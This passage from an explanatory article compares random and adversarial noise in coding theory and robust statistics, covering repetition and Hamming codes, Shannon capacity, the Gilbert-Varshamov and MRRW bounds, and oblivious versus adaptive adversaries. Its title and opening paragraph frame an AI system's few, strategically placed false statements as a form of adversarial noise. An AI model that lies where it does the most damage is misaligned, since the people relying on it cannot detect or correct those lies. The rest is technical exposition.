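# Random and adversarial noise in coding theory and robust statistics, and the cost of strategically placed AI lies

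## What separates a random error from a chosen one

Coding theory studies how to send messages over unreliable media, and robust statistics studies how to draw conclusions from data that are partly wrong. Both fields distinguish random noise from adversarial noise. In random noise, chance alone determines where an error falls and what value it takes. In adversarial noise, an adversary chooses the errors to do the most harm, up to a limit on their number. Even when they are equally frequent, the two kinds of error call for different defences with different overheads. The distinction also applies to an AI system's false statements, which may be few but placed where they do the most damage.

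Suppose a bank sends a message of 100 bits (zeros and ones) and sends every bit three times. The receiving computer takes the majority of each group of three. Interference on the line flips two of the 300 bits at random. The computer misreads the message only if both flips land on copies of the same bit. After the first flip, only 2 of the remaining 299 positions hold copies of that bit, so this happens about once in 150 times. The chance that both flips hit one especially important bit, such as the one that marks a payment as approved, is 3 in 44,850, or about one in 15,000.

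Now suppose someone with access to the line chooses which two bits to flip. They flip two of the three copies of the approval bit, which reverses the majority, and a refused payment goes through every time. An inspector who counted errors would still find two in 300 in both messages.

A full description of noise therefore includes not only the number of errors but also where they fall, what values they take, and what the adversary knows when choosing them. The adversary is whoever or whatever chooses the errors.

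### Codes and estimators

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) set out the standard model of a communication system, which has a source, a transmitter, a channel, a receiver and a destination. The channel is the medium that carries the signal, such as a pair of wires or a beam of light, and noise acts on the signal along the way.

A code is a rule that turns each message into a longer string, its codeword, so that the receiver can recover the message from a damaged copy. The repetition code, for example, sends 1 as 111 and 0 as 000. Its rate, the number of message bits divided by the number of transmitted bits, is 1/3. Rudra, in *Algorithmic Coding Theory*, contrasts repetition with the opposite extreme, the parity code, which adds one bit to the whole message. If the extra bit always makes the number of 1s even, 1011 becomes 10111, and the rate is 4/5. The receiver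 can detect a single flip because it makes the number of 1s odd, but two flips keep the number even and go undetected. If the first two bits flip, the receiver gets 01111, which is the codeword for a different message, 0111.

The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. For example, the distance between 10111 and 01111 is 2. In a good code, the codewords are far apart, and the smallest distance between any two of them determines how many errors the code can always correct.

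A sample is a set of observations, such as 100 readings of one object's weight. An estimator is a rule that turns the sample into a guess at the unknown quantity. The average and the median (the middle reading) are both estimators. An estimator's error has two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from one sample to the next. For example, a scale that reads 2 grams too heavy adds 2 grams to the average, however many readings you take. Variance measures the part that changes between samples because readings scatter.

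By the law of large numbers, the average of independent readings approaches its expected value as the number of readings grows. If each reading has variance σ², the sum of n readings has variance nσ², because the variances of independent readings add. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n, the formula that the textbook notes *Robust estimators* give for the sample mean. The typical error is the square root of this, σ/√n. If single readings scatter by about 1 gram, averaging 100 of them reduces the typical error to about 0.1 gram, and reducing it to about 0.01 gram takes 10,000 readings.

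The same law governs random bit flips. If a channel flips each bit independently with probability 0.1, a string of 1,000 bits will have 100 flips, give or take about 10, and a string of a million will have 100,000, give or take about 300. The share of wrong bits becomes more predictable as strings grow longer, although nobody can predict which bits will be wrong. Defences against random noise rely on this regularity. Chosen errors do not have it, because whoever places them can bunch them together or make them all push the same way.

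### The four questions

Models of random noise fix the probability of an error, while models of adversarial noise usually cap the fraction of errors. In coding theory's standard random model, the binary symmetric channel, each transmitted bit flips independently with probability p, so every bit could flip. The worst-case model allows any pattern of errors in up to a fraction p of the bits. The corresponding quantity in statistics is the contamination fraction ε, the share of the data that does not come from the distribution under study.

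The most common statistical model, Huber contamination, gives each data point a probability ε of being replaced by a draw from some other distribution. The number of bad points in a sample of n is therefore εn only on average, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out. In strong contamination, the adversary inspects the whole sample and can rewrite at most εn points.

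When the data are samples, we must also define what counts as an error. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) distinguishes an adversary that adds points of its choosing, one that deletes points and leaves visible blanks, and one that replaces points. The adversary that replaces points is at least as powerful as the other two.

In the bank's message, the effect of an error depended on its position, because each position in a codeword has a fixed job and anyone who knows the code knows which positions carry the approval bit. The rows of a sample are interchangeable until someone takes the readings, so an adversary gains from choosing which rows to corrupt only if it has already seen the data. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* that an adversary which commits beforehand can only remove good data points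 at random, which makes it equivalent to one that only adds bad points.

Random and chosen errors can differ in the wrong values they produce. A bit has only one wrong value, but a symbol from a larger alphabet has several. In the random model that Rudra describes, a wrong symbol is equally likely to be any of the others, whereas in the worst-case model it may be whichever one does the most harm. A corrupted measurement can take any value, so a single absurd reading can move an average arbitrarily far. A value may also be visibly missing, as when a channel delivers a question mark in place of a bit. Rudra ranks such erasures as strictly milder than flips because the receiver knows where the damage is.

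An oblivious adversary must choose its errors before it sees the transmitted word or the drawn sample, while an adaptive adversary can choose them afterward. An oblivious adversary may still know a lot. In the model used by Canonne and colleagues, it knows both the estimator and the distribution that the data come from.

The tamperer at the bank could have been oblivious, needing to know only where the copies were stored, because flipping two of three copies reverses a bit whatever its value. With a sample, seeing the data gives an adversary more options. If five of 100 weighings may be replaced, an adaptive adversary can overwrite the five heaviest with light readings from within the normal range, which lowers the average without making any single reading look odd. An oblivious adversary has to choose which five to overwrite without seeing any of the readings.

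Whether an adversary provably gains from seeing the data before corrupting it depends on the task. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) shows that for broad classes of contamination, adversaries who see the data first (adaptive) are equivalent to those who don't (oblivious), if we ignore differences in how much data is needed. Canonne and colleagues found a testing problem in which the statistician needs more data against an adaptive adversary.

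The answers to the four questions place the main models on a ladder, with the adversary's freedom growing from top to bottom.

| Model | How many errors | Where they fall | What values they take | What the adversary knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bit flips | Random, pn on average | Random | The opposite bit | There is no adversary |
| Huber contamination | Random, εn on average | Random | Independent draws from one distribution of the adversary's choice | The estimator and the true distribution, but not the sample |
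| Oblivious worst-case errors | At most pn bits or εn points | The adversary's choice, made in advance | The adversary's choice, made in advance; errors may be coordinated | The code or estimator, but not the transmitted word or sample |
| Adaptive worst-case errors | At most pn bits or εn points | The adversary's choice, after looking | The adversary's choice, after looking | Everything, including the transmitted word or sample |

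A guarantee against adaptive errors also covers the milder models, except for a small chance of failure when the number of errors is itself random. Rudra gives the argument for codes. A code that corrects every pattern of up to pn errors in a string of n bits will almost always work on a channel that flips bits at random with probability slightly below p, because the chance of more than pn flips shrinks exponentially with n. A guarantee against random errors doesn't extend to adaptive ones in the same way. In the example of the bank's message, threefold repetition almost always corrects two random flips, but an adversary who chooses where to put them can always defeat it.

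### Broken relays, bad data and real opponents

Textbooks trace the random model of channel noise to Shannon and the worst-case model to Richard Hamming, his colleague at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Hamming's own paper, *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950), describes no adversary and mentions jamming only once, in passing, although Rudra writes that Hamming "modeled the channel as an adversary". Hamming was concerned with two relay computers at the Aberdeen Proving Grounds, whose 8,900 relays failed two or three times a day. The machines could detect a failure, but they ran unattended at night and over weekends, and a detected failure often halted the computation. He wanted them to correct the error and continue. One of his codes adds three check bits to four message bits, and the checks together give the position of any single wrong bit among the seven, whatever caused the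 error.

The adversarial reading of Hamming's work came later. In the 2001 survey *Coding Theory*, Sudan calls Hamming's perspective "adversarial" and Shannon's "probabilistic", and remarks that each man seems to have considered the other's paper far from his own work, even though Shannon used one of Hamming's codes as an example.

John W. Tukey, whom Shannon credited with the word "bit", was apparently the first to recognise how badly some standard statistical methods react to tiny departures from their assumptions, according to Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*. Tukey's 1960 paper mixed observations from a normal distribution with a small share from another normal distribution three times as wide. When a tenth of the data comes from the wide one, Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, puts the efficiency of the average at about 70 percent, so it wastes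 roughly three readings in ten. In Tukey's mixture, chance decided both which observations were bad and what values they took. In 1964 Peter Huber still left to chance which observations were bad, but he allowed their distribution to be unknown, and so as bad as possible. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, counts that work as the founding paper of robust statistics.

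Huber was also thinking of accidental errors, not sabotage. The gross errors that Hampel listed in 1973 were misplaced decimal points, copying mistakes and measurements of the wrong population. He judged 5 to 10 percent of wrong values to be the rule in real data sets, and reported a spot check of medical records at one clinic that found 8 to 12 percent. The distribution of these errors was unknown, though, so a proof that assumed a particular one might fail on the next data set.

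In a proof, "adversary" often means only that the mathematician assumes nothing about where the errors come from. The term applies even in some cases where no data point is faulty. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) notes that the strong contamination model also covers an unaltered sample from a population that differs slightly from the one the statistician assumed.

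Assuming that a channel chooses the worst possible errors can be too cautious. The computer scientist Richard Lipton objected that sunspots, electrical effects and reflected signals cause much of the noise on real channels, and that it is hard to believe such a channel picks its errors with great skill. *Worst Case Complexity* (Lipton, 2009) proposed a compromise in which the channel may choose its errors but has only limited computing power to do so.

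Computer security has to deal with real opponents. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) examined cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which machines identify users and authorise payments. A network under an opponent's control may give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Anderson and Needham called this Satan's computer and contrasted it with the ordinary Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier (2001) explained that a program on Murphy's computer has to withstand random faults, while one on Satan's has to withstand an intelligent adversary that keeps trying to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time.

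In one of their cases, a thief altered only a few digits. A large British bank stored each customer's PIN, in encrypted form, on the magnetic strip of the cash card, so that machines could check it while the central computers were busy overnight. The encrypted PIN was not linked to the account number beside it. Using a card-writing machine, the thief changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN, and emptied the other account. Random damage to the strip would most likely have left a card that every machine rejected.

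Flaws of this kind can go unnoticed for years. Needham helped design a protocol in 1978, and seventeen years passed before anyone found that a third party could get between two users and impersonate one of them. Ordinary use was unlikely to expose the flaw, because honest users and faulty wires almost never produce the messages the attack needs in the right order.

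## Errors in a transmitted message: random flips and chosen flips

Two well-placed flips defeated the bank's threefold repetition. The obvious remedy is to send more copies, which works very well against random flips. Suppose a message has 1,000 bits, the sender transmits each bit r times (with r odd), and the receiver takes the majority of each group. If the channel flips each transmitted bit with probability 1 percent, three copies give a wrong majority only when at least two of them flip, which has probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. With nine copies, at least five have to flip, and the probability drops to about 0.00000001. Only about one message in 80,000 then has any wrong bits after decoding.

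Suppose an adversary instead chooses which bits to flip, up to the same 1 percent of everything transmitted. With three copies per bit, the sender transmits 3,000 bits and the adversary may flip 30 of them. Reversing a majority takes two flips, so the adversary can reverse 15 message bits of its choice. With nine copies, it may flip 90 bits and each reversal takes five flips, so it can reverse 18 message bits.

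| Copies of each bit | Transmitted bits | Flips at 1 percent | Wrong message bits, random flips (average) | Wrong message bits, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 30 | 0.3 | 15 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.01 | 16 |
| 9 | 9,000 | 90 | 0.00001 | 18 |

With r copies of each message bit, the adversary has 10r flips and needs (r + 1)/2 of them to reverse one bit, so it can reverse 20r/(r + 1) bits, rounded down. That number never falls as r grows. It reaches 19 at nineteen copies and stays there. Extra copies increase the number of flips needed for each reversal, but they increase the number available by a slightly larger proportion.

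This depends on the cap being a fraction of the transmission's length. If the adversary had 30 flips in total, however long the transmission, sending 61 copies of each bit would protect the message, because reversing the majority for any bit would take 31 flips. A fixed fraction is the usual assumption because interference and tampering can corrupt more bits in a longer transmission.

Repetition fails against an adversary who can flip a fixed fraction of the transmitted bits, because the only redundancy for each message bit is its own r copies. Those copies are one in a thousand of the 1,000r transmitted bits, whatever r is, and the adversary needs to flip only about half of them. Better codes make each transmitted bit depend on several message bits, so that any change to the message alters a larger share of the codeword. Hamming's seven-bit code does this on a small scale. Each of its three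 check bits covers three of the four message bits, and each message bit is covered by at least two check bits. Changing one message bit therefore changes at least three of the seven transmitted bits.

### Shannon's theorem

Repetition is wasteful against random flips too. It took 9,000 transmitted bits to protect 1,000, and at nine copies per bit, a message of a billion bits would still arrive with about 12 wrong bits. To keep the chance of any error small as messages grow, the sender has to keep adding copies, so the rate falls towards zero.

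Shannon proved in 1948 that the rate need not sink. Every channel of this kind has a capacity, a fixed rate below which longer codewords make the probability of a decoding error as small as the sender likes. For a channel that flips each bit independently with probability p, the capacity is 1 − H(p), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This function, the binary entropy, measures in bits the uncertainty of a coin flip that lands heads with probability p. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands the same way. At p = 0.01 it is 0.081, so the capacity is 0.919. For long messages, about 1,088 transmitted bits are enough for every 1,000 message bits.

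The proof starts with the error patterns that are likely. In a codeword of n bits, the number of flips will almost certainly be close to pn. A particular pattern with exactly pn flips has probability p^(pn) × (1 − p)^((1−p)n), which equals 2^(−nH(p)). Patterns with about pn flips together have nearly all the probability, and each has roughly this much, so there are roughly 2^(nH(p)) of them, a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ possible patterns. For example, if n is 1,250 and p is 1 percent, the channel flips 12.5 bits on average, and the probability of more than 30 flips is less than 1 in 100,000. Of the 2¹²⁵⁰ possible patterns, fewer than 2²⁰⁵ have 30 flips or fewer.

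Shannon then picked the codewords at random. To send 1,000-bit messages in 1,250 bits, one could toss a coin 1,250 times for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, write the results in a codebook, and give the sender and the receiver a copy each. On receiving a word, the receiver looks for a codeword that differs from it in at most 30 positions. The transmitted codeword almost always does, so the main risk is that another codeword does too.

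Every other codeword is random and independent of the received word, so the probability that it is among the fewer than 2²⁰⁵ strings near that word is below 2²⁰⁵/2¹²⁵⁰, or 2⁻¹⁰⁴⁵. There are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such codewords, so the chance that any of them is that close is below 2⁻⁴⁵, about one in 35 trillion. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the channel flipping more than 30 bits. Decoding fails less than once in 100,000 messages, which is slightly better than ninefold repetition, and the code uses 1,250 bits instead of 9,000.

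The same count works for any length n. With 2^(Rn) codewords, where R is the rate, the expected number of impostors near the received word is about 2^(Rn) × 2^(nH(p)) / 2ⁿ. This shrinks to zero as n grows if R is below 1 − H(p). It is an average over all the codebooks the coin could produce, so at least one codebook must do as well as the average.

No code can beat this rate. A receiver that recovers the codeword can compare it with the received word and see which bits flipped. The n received bits must therefore determine both the Rn message bits and the error pattern, which takes about nH(p) more bits to describe, so R + H(p) cannot exceed 1. Alrabiah and Guruswami (2026) recall in *Binary code rate bounds via classical–quantum channels* that at any rate above capacity, the probability of a decoding error tends to one for every code.

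Shannon's proof shows that good codebooks exist but gives no practical way to use one, since nobody can compare a received word with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ codewords. The proof also assumes that the flips are independent of the codebook.

### Minimum distance

A code can correct almost every pattern of 21 flips and still fail on a few. In the random codebook just described, a typical codeword's nearest neighbour differs from it in about 40 of the 1,250 positions. If 21 flips all fall within those 40 positions, the received word is closer to the neighbour than to the transmitted codeword. Random flips would do this about once in 10³⁴ times, but an adversary that knows the codebook and sees the codeword can do it every time.

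Protection against chosen flips therefore depends on the minimum distance d, the smallest Hamming distance between any two different codewords. If the receiver always decodes to the nearest codeword, a code with minimum distance d corrects every pattern of up to (d − 1)/2 flips, rounded down. If a received word were within (d − 1)/2 flips of two different codewords, those codewords would be at most d − 1 flips apart, which is impossible because any two differ in at least d positions.

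This limit is exact, because an adversary with d/2 flips can change half of the positions in which two codewords at distance d differ. The result is equally far from both, so the receiver can only guess. A code can therefore withstand chosen flips in a fraction p of the positions only if any two codewords differ in more than a fraction 2p of them. Coding theorists call d/n the relative distance. Repeating each of 1,000 bits r times gives a relative distance of r/(1,000r), or 0.001, for every r, so the code can withstand chosen flips in fewer than 0.05 percent of the positions.

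### How many codewords fit

To correct chosen errors, a code must therefore keep every pair of codewords far enough apart, which limits how many can fit among the 2ⁿ strings of length n. The ball around a codeword contains all the strings within pn flips of it. If the code corrects every pattern of pn flips, the balls do not overlap, so their total size cannot exceed 2ⁿ. Hamming's seven-bit code meets this limit exactly. Each of its 16 balls contains a codeword and the seven strings one flip away, so together they contain 16 × 8 = 128 = 2⁷ strings.

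For long codewords, a ball of radius pn holds about 2^(nH(p)) strings, so there can be at most about 2^(n(1−H(p))) codewords. This is the Hamming bound, or sphere-packing bound, and its rate, 1 − H(p), equals Shannon's capacity. Long codes can come arbitrarily close to this rate against random flips but not against chosen flips, because the balls would have to fill nearly all the space without overlapping, and in long codes they cannot be packed that tightly. Shannon's codebooks allow the balls to overlap. The overlaps take up a vanishing share of each ball, so a random error almost never lands in one, but an adversary can choose an error that does.

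Gilbert in 1952 and Varshamov in 1957 proved lower bounds on how many codewords can fit at distance at least d from each other. Gilbert's greedy procedure picks any string as the first codeword, crosses out every string within distance d − 1 of it, and repeats with any remaining string until none are left. Each step crosses out at most one ball of radius d − 1, so the number of codewords is at least 2ⁿ divided by the size of that ball. With d just above 2pn, the ball holds about 2^(nH(2p)) strings, and the rate is at least 1 − H(2p).

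Suppose the 1,000-bit message is encoded in 1,165 bits, and the adversary may flip 1 percent of them, or 11. To correct 11 flips, the code needs a minimum distance of 23. Fewer than 2¹⁵⁴ strings lie within 22 flips of any codeword, so the greedy procedure finds at least 2¹⁰¹¹ codewords, more than enough for every 1,000-bit message. The adversary therefore cannot reverse any bits of the message, whereas it reversed 15 under threefold repetition, which uses 3,000 bits.

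In the random codebook of 1,250-bit codewords, on average fewer than one codeword in 2⁸² has a neighbour within 24 positions. Deleting those codewords leaves a code that corrects any 12 chosen flips, again about 1 percent of the bits. They were so rare that they hardly affected Shannon's average, but they all have to be removed to guarantee correction for every message.

The formula 1 − H(2p) is also the capacity of a channel that flips bits at random with probability 2p. Protecting a message against chosen flips therefore requires no more redundancy than protecting it against random flips that are twice as frequent.

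Whether codes can correct chosen flips with less redundancy is one of the oldest open questions in the subject. For codes over small alphabets, including binary ones, nobody has found a family of long codes with a higher rate than Gilbert and Varshamov guaranteed, according to Yuan and Zhu (2026), in *A Θ(n)-Multiplicative Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Linear and Quantum Codes*. Their own result multiplies the guaranteed number of codewords by a factor proportional to n, the codeword length. This gain was already known for unrestricted codes, and they extend it to linear codes of every rate. (In a linear binary code, adding two codewords bit by bit, without carrying, gives another codeword.) A factor of n adds only about log₂ n bits to the message, or about ten bits when n is 1,000, and its effect on the rate approaches zero as codewords get longer.

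The greedy procedure is as impractical as Shannon's codebook because it has to work through 2ⁿ strings. More structured codes avoid part of this difficulty. *Linear time encodable binary code achieving GV bound* (Brehm and Resch, 2025) presents rate-1/2 binary codes that approach the Gilbert-Varshamov distance and that a sender can encode in time proportional to their length. This does not by itself give the receiver a fast way to decode.

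### The limit at one quarter

The rate reaches zero once the adversary can flip about a quarter of the bits, well short of half. Suppose two codewords differ in half of their positions. The adversary can flip half of those positions, a quarter of the codeword, and leave the received word equally far from both. Plotkin proved in 1960 that every large binary code contains a pair of codewords about this close or closer.

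The proof is by counting. When M codewords are written one above the other, each column contains some number k of 1s and M − k 0s, so k(M − k) pairs of codewords differ there, which is at most M²/4. Since there are M(M − 1)/2 pairs in total, the average pair differs in at most a fraction M/(2(M − 1)) of the columns, and at least one pair differs in no more columns than the average. This fraction is 1 for two codewords, which can differ everywhere, and barely more than one half for 1,000.

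The rate against chosen flips is zero from p = 1/4 upwards. If an adversary may flip 26 percent of the bits, every pair of codewords must differ in more than 52 percent of the positions, and the formula allows at most 25 such codewords. The sender can then convey less than five bits of information, however long the codewords are. If the adversary may flip one third of the bits, at most two codewords are possible, so the sender can convey only a yes or a no. At exactly one quarter, the number of codewords may grow with their length, but so slowly that a codeword of a million bits carries less than 19 bits of message.

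Random flips at the same frequency leave a capacity of 0.189, so each message bit requires about 5.3 transmitted bits. The capacity is positive for every p below one half.

Plotkin's counting argument also limits the rate when p is below one quarter. If we sort the codewords into groups by their first n − 2d bits, any two codewords in a group differ only in the last 2d positions, and in at least half of those. The same argument then shows that each group is small. There are 2^(n−2d) groups, so the rate is at most 1 − 2d/n, or 1 − 4p. This bound is tighter than the Hamming bound at p = 0.2 (0.2 compared with 0.278) but looser at p = 0.05 (0.8 compared with 0.714).

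The threshold of one quarter is specific to the binary alphabet. Two symbols drawn at random from an alphabet of q symbols differ with probability 1 − 1/q, and a code of positive rate can have a relative distance up to that value but not beyond it. The tolerable share of chosen errors is half that value, or about 49.8 percent of the symbols for bytes, which take 256 values. No alphabet raises the threshold above one half, because an adversary that controls half of the symbols can replace half of one codeword with the matching symbols of another. Large alphabets also allow better codes than the greedy procedure produces. Yuan and Zhu note that algebraic-geometric codes exceed the Gilbert-Varshamov rate for alphabets whose size is a perfect square no smaller than 49.

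### Upper bounds since 1977

For p between 0 and 1/4, the best achievable rate against chosen flips lies between the Gilbert-Varshamov guarantee and the best proven upper bound. From 1977 to 2026, that upper bound was the one by McEliece, Rodemich, Rumsey and Welch (MRRW).

Their method extends Plotkin's. For any code, let A_i be the number of codewords at distance i from a given codeword, averaged over the code. Plotkin's count shows that the average distance, including each codeword's zero distance to itself, is at most n/2, which is a single inequality in the A_i. In 1973 Delsarte found a family of linear inequalities that the A_i must satisfy in every code. No code can have more codewords than these inequalities permit, and finding that maximum is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

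Nobody knew how to calculate the exact optimum for long codewords, so McEliece and colleagues proved an upper limit on it. The simpler of their two formulas limits the rate of a code with relative distance δ to H(1/2 − √(δ(1 − δ))). At δ = 0.4, which corresponds to chosen flips in 20 percent of the positions, this limit is 0.0815, less than half of Plotkin's bound. The other formula gives a tighter limit when δ is below about 0.273 and the same limit above that.

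On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published a proof of a tighter cap on the rate at every relative distance between 0 and 1/2. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the proof to an internal version of its Astra model, which later formalised it in the proof checker Lean. MathWorld's *McEliece-Rodemich-Rumsey-Welch Bound* gives the new formula beside the old ones and confirms that the new cap is strictly lower throughout this range.

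A later geometric version of the older proof attaches one vector to each codeword and counts how many such vectors fit into a space of limited dimension. Barg (2026), in *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds*, explains that OpenAI's proof attaches a subspace to each codeword instead and counts how many such subspaces fit. Barg describes the gain as small but conceptually important.

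In the same month, Alrabiah and Guruswami reached a closely related improvement by using Shannon's theory to limit Hamming's codes. They look for a noisy channel over which every code with relative distance δ can be decoded. The rate of such a code cannot exceed the channel's capacity, so a lower capacity gives a stronger bound. The easiest example is the channel that flips bits at random with probability just below δ/2. A code with relative distance δ corrects nearly all of this channel's errors, so the code's rate is at most 1 − H(δ/2), which is again the Hamming bound.

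Their stronger version requires less of the decoder. Suppose a decoder always outputs some codeword and, on average, at most a fraction b of the output bits are wrong. Whenever it outputs the wrong codeword, at least a fraction δ of the bits are wrong, so it can be wrong at most a fraction b/δ of the time. If b is less than δ, the decoder succeeds with probability at least 1 − b/δ, however long the codewords are. Above capacity, the probability of success would fall to zero as the codewords got longer, so the code's rate is at most the capacity. The argument can therefore use a noisier channel, with a lower capacity, than the Hamming bound permits.

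With ordinary channels, this argument gives a rate of at most 0.702 at δ = 0.1, compared with 0.714 from the Hamming bound. To get a tighter bound, Alrabiah and Guruswami used imaginary channels whose outputs are quantum states. The proof uses only a channel's capacity, so nobody has to build one. One of these channels reproduces the simpler MRRW bound exactly, and a noisier variant improves on it. Barg showed that this improved bound is the same function as one of OpenAI's two formulas, although the proofs look entirely different.

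*The Honeycomb Framework for Code Bounds* (Gay, Jeronimo and Liu, 2026) tightened the bound again in August over part of the range. At the end of September, *The half-rate linear programming bound for binary codes is 1/2 − 1/π* (Salmon, 2026) gave the exact optimum of Delsarte's program for codes of rate 1/2. Two weeks later, *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres* (Salmon, 2026) gave it for every relative distance. This is the strongest upper bound now known for long binary codes, and the last binary result listed in November in *Quantum channel bounds for constant-composition codes* (Akhiiarov, Boyvalenkov and colleagues, 2026).

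The work of 2026 lowered the upper bound on the rate only slightly. At a relative distance of 0.1, the bound was 0.69274 in MRRW, 0.69256 in OpenAI and 0.69252 in Salmon, while the Gilbert-Varshamov guarantee is 0.53100. These improvements closed about a tenth of a percent of the gap between the upper bound and the guarantee, compared with about 2.5 percent at a relative distance of 0.25. Small changes in the rate still greatly affect the number of codewords, because the rate is an exponent. For codewords of 100,000 bits, lowering the bound by 0.0002 divides the permitted number by about a million.

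Delsarte's inequalities cannot yield a lower cap, because Salmon computed the program's true optimum. The same paper shows that the quantum-channel method, with the best possible choice of channel, reaches the same limit. Closing the remaining gap will require better codes or a different kind of upper bound.

A linear code with relative distance δ corrects all chosen flips up to a fraction δ/2. Alrabiah and Guruswami point to the question of whether every long linear code with that distance also corrects random flips nearly all the way up to δ. If so, its rate could not exceed the channel capacity at δ, which is 1 − H(δ), and the Gilbert-Varshamov guarantee would be the best that linear codes can do. At δ = 0.1, existing proofs cover random flips only up to about 5.3 percent.

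### The price of protection

The table compares the highest rates for long binary codes when a fraction p of the bits flip. The last column follows from the formula in Salmon's October paper.

| Fraction flipped, p | Random flips: capacity | Chosen flips: guaranteed rate (Gilbert-Varshamov) | Chosen flips: upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.919 | 0.859 | 0.918 |
| 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.531 | 0.693 |
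| 0.10 | 0.531 | 0.278 | 0.459 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.029 | 0.081 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0 | 0 |

When errors are rare, protecting a message against chosen flips takes only slightly more transmitted bits than protecting it against random flips. At a 1 percent error rate, every 1,000 message bits need about 1,088 transmitted bits against random flips and at most 1,165 against chosen ones, an increase of 7 percent or less. At 10 percent, they need about 1,880 bits against random flips and between 2,180 and 3,600 against chosen ones. At 20 percent, they need 3,600 against random flips and between 12,300 and 34,400 against chosen ones. At 25 percent, 5,300 bits are enough if the flips are random, but chosen flips can defeat a code of any length.

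When half of the transmitted bits are redundant (a rate of 1/2), a good code can withstand random flips in up to 11 percent of the positions. Some codes can withstand chosen flips in about 5.5 percent of the positions, and Salmon's September result rules out any code that withstands more than about 9.1 percent.

Redundancy can protect a message against chosen errors, but simple repetition does not, and in the repetition example the damage grew slightly as the number of copies increased. A good code of 1,165 bits fully protects a message that the same adversary could damage even after the sender had repeated every bit nine times. The sender needs redundancy that encodes the message bits jointly, so that no small group of positions decides any one bit, and a firm limit on the share of positions the adversary can flip. Such codes withstand every possible choice of flips if that share is below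 one quarter, but fail above it however much redundancy the sender adds.

These losses apply when the adversary sees the whole codeword before choosing its flips, the receiver must output a single message, and the sender and receiver share no secret. They shrink if the adversary must choose its flips in advance, if the receiver may return a short list of candidates, or if the sender and receiver share a secret key.

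## How the price changes with what the adversary knows

To protect a 1,000-bit message against an adversary that may flip 20 percent of the transmitted bits, the sender has to transmit at least 12,300 bits, compared with 3,600 if the flips are random. This adversary knows the code and the message, sees the whole codeword before choosing its flips, and has unlimited time to calculate. If it knows less, the sender needs fewer bits, often as few as for random flips, even though the adversary can still flip 20 percent of them.

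### Flips chosen in advance

An oblivious adversary fixes its error pattern before it sees the transmission, though it may know the code and even the message. Guruswami and Smith (2018), in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, call such channels additive because they add an error pattern that does not depend on the codeword. The model covers both independent random flips and bursts that damage a long run of neighbouring bits.

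A deterministic encoder always produces the same codeword for a given message. An oblivious adversary that knows the message can therefore compute the codeword and choose its flips as if it had read the transmission. All the limits on worst-case errors then apply, including the rate of zero when p is 1/4 or more.

A randomised encoder removes this advantage. For each transmission, it randomly picks one of many codewords that stand for the same message. The receiver doesn't know which one was picked and has to recover the message regardless. The adversary fixed its error pattern before the pick, so it doesn't know which codeword the pattern will hit. With a suitable randomised encoder, the achievable rate returns to 1 − H(p), the capacity for random flips.

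A deterministic encoder can match this rate only under a weaker guarantee, which assumes that the message is random and unknown to the adversary. The guarantee allows each error pattern to make decoding fail for a small share of messages. The code cannot be linear, because an error pattern that leaves one codeword of a linear code closer to a different codeword does the same to every codeword.

Information theorists reached these results by studying arbitrarily varying channels, in which the channel has several states and can switch between them in any way from one bit to the next. Oblivious flips need only two states, one that leaves the bit alone and one that flips it, with a cap on how often the second occurs. Csiszár and Narayan determined the capacity of such capped channels in the 1980s, and Langberg later gave another proof for oblivious flips. Both proofs relied on random codes, so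 neither gave a practical decoder. Guruswami and Smith built the first codes that reach 1 − H(p) against oblivious flips and can be encoded and decoded efficiently.

### Seeing one bit at a time

Suppose the adversary sees each bit only as it passes and remembers none of the earlier ones. Guruswami and Smith proved that even this adversary can force the rate to zero when p is above 1/4, if the receiver must return a single message.

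Before the transmission starts, the adversary picks a message at random and encodes it as the sender would, using its own random bits if the encoder is randomized, to produce a decoy codeword. As each real bit passes, the adversary compares it with the decoy's bit in that position and, only if the two differ, flips the real bit with probability one half.

For example, let the real codeword be 10110100 and the decoy 11010001. They differ in positions 2, 3, 6 and 8. If the adversary's coin tosses select positions 2 and 6 to flip, the receiver gets 11110000, which is two flips from each codeword. Had the sender transmitted 11010001 with 10110100 as the decoy, flips in positions 3 and 8 would have produced the same string with the same probability. The receiver cannot tell which codeword was real, so any rule it uses will be wrong half the time.

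Plotkin's counting argument shows that two codewords picked independently from any code differ, on average, in at most half of their positions. The attack flips about half of the positions where they differ, so it changes at most a quarter of the transmission on average. An adversary allowed to change slightly more than a quarter can complete the attack often enough to make reliable communication impossible. Randomising the encoder doesn't help, because the adversary can run the encoder too. Limiting the adversary's computing power doesn't help either, because once it has the decoy codeword, each step takes only a comparison and a coin toss.

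An oblivious adversary can't carry out this attack because it doesn't know where the real codeword and the decoy differ. It could instead flip every position in which the decoy has a 1. The received string would then be the bit-by-bit sum of the two codewords, and the receiver couldn't tell which was real. But a typical codeword has 1s in about half of its positions, so an oblivious adversary needs twice as many flips to stop communication altogether as one that sees the current bit.

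### Seeing the past but not the future

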